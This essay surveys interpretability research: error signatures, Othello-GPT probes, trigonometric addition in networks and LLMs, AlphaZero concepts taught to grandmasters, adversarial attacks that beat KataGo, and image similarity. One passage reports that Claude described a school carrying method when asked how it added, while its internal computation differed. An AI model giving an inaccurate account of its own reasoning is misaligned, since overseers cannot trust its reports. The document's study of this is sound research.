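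Suppose the crow's estimates scatter around the true number by about 15%. It would choose correctly between 10 and 20 seeds over 99% of the time, but between 18 and 20 only about 69%. Its accuracy would again exceed 99% with 100 and 200 seeds, because only the ratio matters. A crow that counted and seldom lost its place would find 18 against 20 almost as easy as 10 against 20, but would take much longer to count 200. We can therefore distinguish the two explanations by the crow's mistakes, since both predict success on easy choices.

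Gribkova and colleagues used similar reasoning on octopus suckers. A sucker touched at one point on its rim moves accurately towards or away from that point. Many mechanisms could produce this movement. If two points are stimulated at once, a mechanism that averages its inputs should send the sucker between them, as happens when a certain sea slug turns. Early results suggest that the sucker instead responds to one point and ignores the other.

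Researchers can only derive signatures for mechanisms they have thought of, which limits the method's use on unfamiliar minds. A profile that matches none of these signatures would at least show that their list of mechanisms is incomplete.

### Signatures in language models

Psychologists have catalogued many puzzles that people get wrong in predictable ways, so a model that reasons as people do should make the same mistakes. The Decoder reports on a study that gave such puzzles to seven language models. GPT-4, released in 2023, did best, giving both a correct answer and a correct explanation 69.2% of the time. Its answers were human-like, whether right or wrong, 73.3% of the time, so only about 4% were human-like mistakes. Most of the models' wrong answers came from inconsistent logic or miscalculation. Judged only by its correct answers, GPT-4 would seem fairly close to people, but its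 errors suggest that it reaches its answers by a different process.

The result would have been harder to interpret if the models had made the mistakes people make. Famous puzzles appear in the training text along with their tempting wrong answers, so a model could reproduce a human bias without sharing its cause. This problem does not arise with crows, which have not learned from such text.

Another test comes from research on infants. If a toy is hidden several times in place A and then, in full view, in place B, babies often still reach for A. Researchers adapted this test by showing models several questions whose correct answer was option A, followed by one whose answer was B. According to a summary by PromptLayer, a company that makes tools for AI developers, models often chose A on arithmetic questions, but less often on common-sense ones. Larger models made the error less often, and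 college students rarely made it. One shared error is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a model may just be continuing the pattern in its prompt. A fuller comparison would test whether the models' errors vary with the same factors as infants' errors, such as a longer delay.

The most informative signatures come from what is known about the model itself. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this with a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Anyone who decodes it by rule will do equally well whatever the message says. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of probable messages and 13% of improbable ones. In 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1, a model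 trained to reason at length before answering, did far better overall but was still more accurate on probable messages.

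## Othello and addition: familiar tasks solved with unfamiliar variables

A model's mistakes can show that it solves a problem differently from people, but researchers usually have to look inside the model to find out what it does instead. They have done this most thoroughly for the board game Othello and for addition, where they know the rules and can check every answer.

### A model trained on lists of moves

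In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, each written only as a list of squares. The training data didn't include the rules or show the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. A version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, which shows that the model hadn't simply memorised games.

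Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the model's activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%. The nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the model, so they were detecting something the model had learned. These results suggested that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear way.

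An intervention seemed to confirm this. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model with different labels. The probes distinguished the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from those of the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from about 75% with black and white labels to as much as 99.6%, slightly higher than that of the earlier nonlinear probes.

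To see why the labels mattered so much, suppose the activation's value along one direction is +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours.

| Player to move | Value for a black disc | Value for a white disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 (mine) | −1 (yours) |
| White | −1 (yours) | +1 (mine) |

Over a whole game, the values for black discs average about zero, as do those for white discs, so no fixed weight on this direction can separate the two colours. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply this value by another value in the activation that records whose turn it is, which a nonlinear probe can learn to do but a linear probe can't. The model's code was simple, and the probe was doing the complicated conversion into black and white. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the more general problem that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board.

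The linear probes had probably found the empty squares and learned little about colour, which would explain their 75% accuracy. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

"Mine" and "yours" suit the task better than black and white. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it, so a model that tracks "mine" can apply the same rule on every turn. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense in hindsight. Researchers can infer from the rules that they should look for the board position, but a position can be described in terms of black and white or "mine" and "yours", and people usually use black and white, as a spectator would.

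This case worries me because the black-and-white description had passed the usual tests. Editing activations with the nonlinear probe cut the average number of wrong predictions per position from 2.72 to 0.12. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction instead cut it to 0.10, which is hardly different. Othello-GPT would have seemed to have the concept of a black disc under Freiesleben's test, which requires activity on instances of a concept and a causal effect on predictions. The intervention showed that the model uses the board, but it couldn't distinguish between two descriptions of the same board, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other.

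The new description was better because it was simpler and explained more. Editing the board took one vector addition instead of several rounds of optimisation. It also explained why some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, and so switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

Simplicity depends on the formula a researcher has in mind, though. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron looks like a nonlinear code for distance, but it may be a direct code for the quantity the model uses to calculate gravity, which depends on the square of the distance.

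A label-free method might not have found the board any sooner. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later paper on Othello-GPT, cites a report titled "Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT".

### What the board doesn't explain

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models trained on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout, with very similar features. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers generally describe the model as first updating the board and then using it to work out the legal moves.

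Working out the board first can't be Othello-GPT's whole procedure for finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move onwards, the model often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

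They also found an unexpected variable, a linear record in the model of which discs the latest move has flipped. Subtracting this record for one disc usually changed the model's predictions to match a board on which that disc hadn't flipped. A person updating a board would flip discs one move at a time, but an eight-layer transformer can't do this for a game of up to 60 moves. It isn't clear how the model uses the record.

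Of the four kinds of divergence, "mine" and "yours" are an example of a different grouping of familiar things. Addition is a clearer example of the second kind, an unfamiliar method for a familiar task.

### Adding numbers by rotating a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock of 12, 8 + 7 = 3, and most people would add the numbers to get 15, then subtract 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock of 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those first and took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right too, by which time it had learned to add using trigonometry.

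The method is easier to follow on a clock of 12. Each number becomes a point on a circle, 30° further round for each hour, and the network stores the cosine and sine of the angle:

8 → (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.50, −0.87)

7 → (cos 210°, sin 210°) = (−0.87, −0.50)

It then combines the two points using the standard identities for the sum of two angles, α and β:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

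sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

With these numbers, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, which gives the point at 90°, where the 3 is. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same place.

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2π(8 + 7 − c)/12)

At c = 3 the angle is 2π, a full turn, so the score is 1, the highest possible. But 2 and 4 both score 0.87, and on a clock of 113 the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. A small error could easily tip the choice. The network avoids this by using several circles at once and adding up the scores:

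score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Here n is the size of the clock, and each circle has its own frequency k, the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on goes round before it returns to the start. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another. For 8 + 7 on a clock of 12, adding a second circle with k = 5 has this effect:

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 1 and k = 5 |
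|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, its immediate neighbours score about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores half as much as the right one.

Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of this form explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The researchers had first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased. They then used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to identify the frequencies. So they could start from structure in the network and work out what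 it was for afterwards.

### One algorithm or two?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and reported that similar networks sometimes use another, which they called the Pizza. The Clock requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention can do. When the researchers held attention constant, the network instead averaged the two points, giving a point inside the circle.

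For 8 + 7, the average lies in the direction of 225°. For 1 + 2, which also makes 3, it lies at 45°, exactly opposite. On a clock of 12, every pair that adds up to 3 has its average somewhere on this line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only needs to find the nearest line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The score becomes

score(c) = |cos(π(a − b)/n)| · cos(2π(a + b − c)/n)

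The first factor is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For instance, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles makes up for this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

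This looked like good evidence that networks can learn quite different solutions to the same task. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both solutions are versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from several partial clues. For example, 3 is the only number on a 12-hour clock that is divisible by 3 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, though less sharply, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

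In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded trained networks from Zhong and colleagues and looked at the inputs to whole groups of neurons that share a frequency. The inputs formed nearly the same disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

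So whether the task has one solution or several depends partly on how detailed the description is. All these researchers agree that the networks place numbers on circles with particular frequencies. They disagree about how the networks combine the numbers, even though the networks are tiny and every weight is available. In this case, the representation was much easier to establish than the algorithm.

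### How a fly adds directions

Fruit flies also compute with angles. When the wind pushes a fly sideways, the fly travels in a different direction from the one it is facing. To work out its direction of travel relative to its surroundings, it has to combine the direction it is facing with the direction it is moving relative to its body.

*Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* describes a circuit that adds vectors. Four groups of neurons each represent one vector. The fly's heading sets the vectors' angles, and its movement relative to its body sets their lengths. Another group of neurons adds the four vectors, and its activity tracks the fly's direction of travel.

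A row of neurons can represent an arrow as a wave. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes such a code in the bee, where each side of one brain structure has eight columns of neurons representing directions 45° apart, and the activity across them follows a sine wave. In a code like this, the position of the peak can give the arrow's direction, φ, and the height its length, r:

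activity in the column for direction θ = r cos(θ − φ)

Waves are useful here because adding two of them column by column also adds the arrows they represent. Suppose a fly faces north and moves forwards and to the right at the same speed. One wave is cos θ, which peaks at north, and the other is cos(θ − 90°), which peaks at east. They add up to 1 + 0 in the north column, 0.71 + 0.71 in the north-east column and 0 + 1 in the east column. The total is 1.41 cos(θ − 45°), which peaks at north-east, the direction the fly is moving.

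Two arrows would be enough, one for forwards and backwards and one for left and right, if each could also be negative. But these neurons can only pass on a signal when they are active, so each direction needs its own group. The wiring of this part of the brain may also allow other calculations. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* concludes that the network there could in principle compute arbitrary vectors.

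The Pizza algorithm also starts by adding arrows. The fly can stop there because it needs the direction of the combined arrow. The Pizza network needs the sum of two angles, but adding two arrows of equal length gives a direction halfway between them, so the network needs further steps. Waves seem to be a convenient way to store an angle in both systems, even though one evolved and the other learned from a list of sums.

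### Addition in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also arrange numbers in circles, as small networks trained only on modular addition do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model represents a number by its position on a line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. Position on the circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix.

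To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then inserted a helix fitted to the original number. This restored the original answer's score almost as much as inserting the full original activation did (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale), and more than inserting a general summary of the activation with the same number of dimensions (6.1). A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

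Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models then rotate the two helices to make the helix for the sum, much like the Clock, but they couldn't isolate the calculation that does this. For division, multiplication and solving simple equations, the general summary did better than the helix, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal digits also amount to a helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on, so the models' way of representing numbers is less foreign than the trigonometry makes it look.

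Research in 2026 has made the waves weaker evidence, because two networks can both have them without having learned the same thing about numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every type of model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could read a number's last digit well from the transformer and no better than chance from the LSTM, where the differences between numbers with the same last digit were large enough to obscure the wave.

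### Six months after August

Months and weekdays also lie on circles in language models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. A researcher who knows about the Clock would probably expect the model to rotate half a turn around the circle of months instead.

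They established this by moving internal states between prompts. When they inserted the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Across the questions about months, more than 60% of the answers were the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none was a month. In the other direction, inserting the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February.

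The sum does involve circles, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. In one layer, 28 neurons do much of the adding, and the same ones work on months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. This method also explains some of the model's mistakes. For example, it often gets "twenty months after October" wrong because it has trouble turning 30 into a month, although it may have correctly added 10 and 20.

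Here, researchers might have projected a concept from another network onto the model, but the model's actual method was closer to what a person would do.

### What Claude says it does

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

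This may be more like the helix than it sounds, because the helix's circle of period 10 carries the last digit, while its line and circle of period 100 carry the approximate size. But the models are different and may not all add in the same way. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reports that other researchers have found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in some language models, which is closer to the method taught in school.

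When the researchers asked Claude how it got its answer, it described that school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. So a model's fluent account of a familiar method is poor evidence that it uses that method. Anthropic also says that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model.

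### Did the tasks make this easy?

In each case, the model's variables or methods were unfamiliar, but researchers could describe them with existing mathematics. This is encouraging, but it may be partly due to their choice of tasks.

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for interpretation. Moving every number the same distance round the clock leaves the structure of the problem unchanged, and mathematicians have long known that waves are the natural tool for problems with this symmetry. Researchers could also test the network on every possible input. In Othello, they can see from the rules why "mine" is a better variable than "black". They have no comparable way to work out which variables a model should use to judge whether a letter is polite.

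The description also has to be short, because the weights already describe the network completely. The network trained on addition modulo 113 produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of numbers, and five waves account for most of the variation in them. A model's judgment of politeness may not have any summary that short.

The language models extend the result somewhat, because Llama learned from ordinary text and its adding neurons were also active on questions about months that contained no plus sign. But those questions are still arithmetic. These results show that people can understand unfamiliar methods when the task has an exact solution, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks that people do well without being able to explain how. Chess is an intermediate case, because its rules are as exact as Othello's but nobody has a formula for a good move.

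## Chess: concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person without seeing a human game. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore lines of play before choosing a move. Nobody can calculate what such a network ought to represent, but researchers can compare it with the many chess concepts people have developed over centuries.

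### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on every layer of the network at many stages of its training. Some of the probes' labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote formulas for another 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

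The probes could read many of these concepts from the trained network, but usually not from the board position alone or from an untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute them. Many emerged after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Unlike a language model, AlphaZero can't have learned these concepts from people, so it presumably learned them because they help it win.

Some of AlphaZero's versions of chess concepts differ from ours. The probe for Stockfish's overall score made 12 especially large errors in White's favour, all in positions where White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead even without search.

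For most concepts, accuracy rose over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues also used a label-free method to break down the later layers' activations, but couldn't explain most of the resulting components. If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, the later layers are a good place to look for them.

### Finding a concept in a plan

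Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find such concepts and teach them to grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They write M − H for what the machine knows and people don't, which is similar to the X of Pierucci and colleagues. But M − H also includes new ways of using known ideas, so its criteria are looser than those for X.

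They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line it prefers and others it rejects. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line brings about more of some concept, and that this concept is a direction v in the network's activations. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected one, they look for the v that

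minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which leaves out those irrelevant to the concept. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose activations had only three numbers. After one move they are (2, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 0) in the rejected one, and after two moves they are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so we also require the preferred line's dot product with v to be at least 1 higher after each move. The smallest solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first number and gives a difference of 1 after one move and 2 after two.

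The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly studied has 16,384 numbers, but they followed each line of play for only five or ten moves. Many vectors will satisfy the few conditions this provides, and some will describe only the position they came from. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different points leaves fewer candidate vectors.

They also checked the approach on concepts people already know. Adding the vector for a known strategic theme to AlphaZero's activations helped it solve puzzles on that theme, so those vectors affect its play. The main test for the newly discovered concepts was whether another player could learn them.

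### Filters for teachability and novelty

The first student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. As the student, they picked the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Selecting students this way eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. In the examples they report, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

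Students trained on prototypes did better on new prototypes than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they also did better on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, in which case passing this filter doesn't prove that a vector captures one distinct idea.

For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network. In the layer they mainly studied, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw positions varied in nearly the same number of directions (728 against 730). A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. For example, if human games moved the activations only north–south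 and east–west, and AlphaZero's games also moved them up and down, a vector pointing up would pass. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The filter finds ideas that are rare in human games, but people may still know them. A grandmaster could know an idea well and avoid it because it takes too much calculation in a timed game.

### The test with four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best players, took part. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

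| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The final "15" may be a misprint for 16, since the article gives this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. Either way, all four players improved, and their combined score rose from a quarter of the puzzles to just under half.

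Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is some evidence of improvement, but not overwhelming.

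The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the grandmasters had no control group like the student networks trained on random positions. After a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero makes a quiet, odd-looking move, a player might simply start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas. A second group could have studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games and then taken the same final test. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so the result for each concept comes from one person and four puzzles at each stage. A slightly easier final set could produce a gain by itself.

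Matching AlphaZero's moves is also an imperfect measure of learning. Grandmasters often mentioned its move in their notes on the final puzzles and then played something else, so the scores may understate what they learned. In other cases, AlphaZero's move may have had nothing useful to learn from. For example, it forced an immediate draw in one position, and a grandmaster objected that other moves also draw but give the opponent a chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero's training gives it no reason to prefer those moves, because it assumes an opponent as strong as itself.

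### A concept without a name

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of these puzzles, the natural move puts White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, then retreats it to e3 after a black pawn advances to attack it. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, though the same sacrifice would lose without that pawn move.

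Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen for a quick attack are old ideas, but sacrificing the queen for a slow, long-term advantage may be new. In another puzzle for the same concept, however, White prepares to advance a pawn from near its own king, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. They describe the concept as involving improving one's own pieces and exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, which would fit many good chess moves. They also compared the concept's vector with those for known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces.

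Schut and colleagues argue that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound familiar, and that a truly new one may need a new word. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to check. Researchers could test the concept without naming it by asking several players who had studied it to sort unfamiliar positions into those that show it and those that don't. If the players' answers matched one another and the classification given by the vector, the players would probably have learned the same thing. Schut and colleagues instead suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would be a simple form of teaching through dialogue.

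Of the four kinds of divergence, this case seems to fall between a different grouping of familiar things and a new concept that people can learn. Schut and colleagues suspect that much of the difference lies in priorities. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. One grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's quiet pawn moves strong but still "within [the] human perspective". The method could hardly have found a concept that people cannot express, since it kept only concepts that a student could learn from examples.

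### Do human concepts fade in the later layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, make a stronger claim about a different program, that its "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens". The program is a transformer with 270 million parameters that reads the position as text and plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers probed four of its 18 layers for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares from which a knight is hard to dislodge). Probe accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, compared with 50% for guessing.

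A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers of a chess network only have to output an evaluation of a move, so they can discard the information that led to it. This loss would be most severe at the token from which the network produces the evaluation, and two of the three probes that Lomasov and colleagues used read only that token.

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in AlphaZero. Probes could detect imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, in the early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs. Imbalance also had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. In contrast, the threat of immediate checkmate, which matters a lot when choosing a move, became easier to detect all the way through the network.

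Two other results fit these explanations less well. The third probe read all the tokens, so it should have found concepts that had merely moved elsewhere, yet its accuracy also declined. That decline is weak evidence, because the probe was poor from the start, scoring 57–67% on ordinary chess where the best one scored 77–86%. The results from AlphaZero are a bigger problem for both explanations. Schut and colleagues tested it on strategic themes from the same collection of puzzles, and their vectors still held for 90–92% of test cases in its final layers. So a very strong player need not lose human concepts while choosing a move, whether by drift or by discarding them. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and Lomasov and colleagues used only six of the themes.

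The early layers may also look more human than they are. By layer 2 the network has hardly processed the board, so a probe might detect central pawns almost directly from the input. McGrath and colleagues compared their probes with ones trained on the raw board and on an untrained network, but Lomasov and colleagues report neither comparison.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%, and they concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns. That conclusion fits the network's much weaker play in Chess960. Probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse for several concepts, but they had only 40 positions per concept to learn from.

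Discarding explains the falling accuracy at least as well as drift does, and it assumes less. An intervention could help decide between them. If removing the direction for knight outposts at layer 5 changed the network's moves, but removing it at layer 15 did not, the network would have used the concept earlier and stopped by layer 15. To show drift, researchers would have to find something in the late layers that affects the move and that human concepts don't account for. Both explanations could be true of the same network, and the unexplained components in AlphaZero's later layers are compatible with that.

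### A shape that Go programs misjudge

A program can also lack a concept that people have, even if it plays far better than they do. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, so judging which groups are safe is a basic skill.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

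The attacker isn't a good Go player. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Tony Wang, a novice on the team, convincingly beat it. Another member, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

The researchers then compared KataGo's activations on a position containing a ring with its activations on the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels.

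That training was the first defence, and it stopped the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) showed that it didn't stop new ones. One of their attackers won 56% of games against a version of KataGo from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. They then put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo examined the same number of positions. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

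KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might learn a local rule for safety that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which isn't restricted to building up from small neighbourhoods, and it still lost 78% of games to a ring attack. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

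Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily. The differences in layer 26 suggest that KataGo represents something about rings, although they may only reflect its misjudgement. The evidence that it lacks the general concept is stronger. Each new variation of the ring could defeat a program that had trained on the earlier ones, although people found the new rings only subtly different and no harder to defend against.

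Ordinary games would probably not have revealed any of this. A probe for "this group is safe" that was trained and tested on ordinary games could score well because groups in those games seldom form large rings. Wang and colleagues found the difference by having a program search for positions in which KataGo fails. Researchers could use the same kind of search to test whether a probe's label matches the category a model uses.

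## Image models: similarity to people and to each other

Researchers could show that KataGo had misjudged a ring of stones because it later lost the ring. No rule determines whether a fox is more like a cat or a starfish, so researchers compare image models with people instead. They give both the same task and use the answers to infer which properties each relies on.

### The odd-one-out task

Participants see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. They aren't told how to judge similarity, and the third object affects how they compare the other two. For example, they might pair a fire engine with a tomato if the third object is a lump of coal, but not if it is an ambulance. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used 1.45 million such choices about 1,854 objects. The collection has since grown to 4.7 million choices by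 more than 12,000 people, covering 0.44% of the possible triplets.

To turn choices into dimensions, researchers give each object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. Each place in the list is one dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the most similar pair is the likeliest to stay together:

P(i and j stay together) = exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ · wₖ) + exp(wⱼ · wₖ)]

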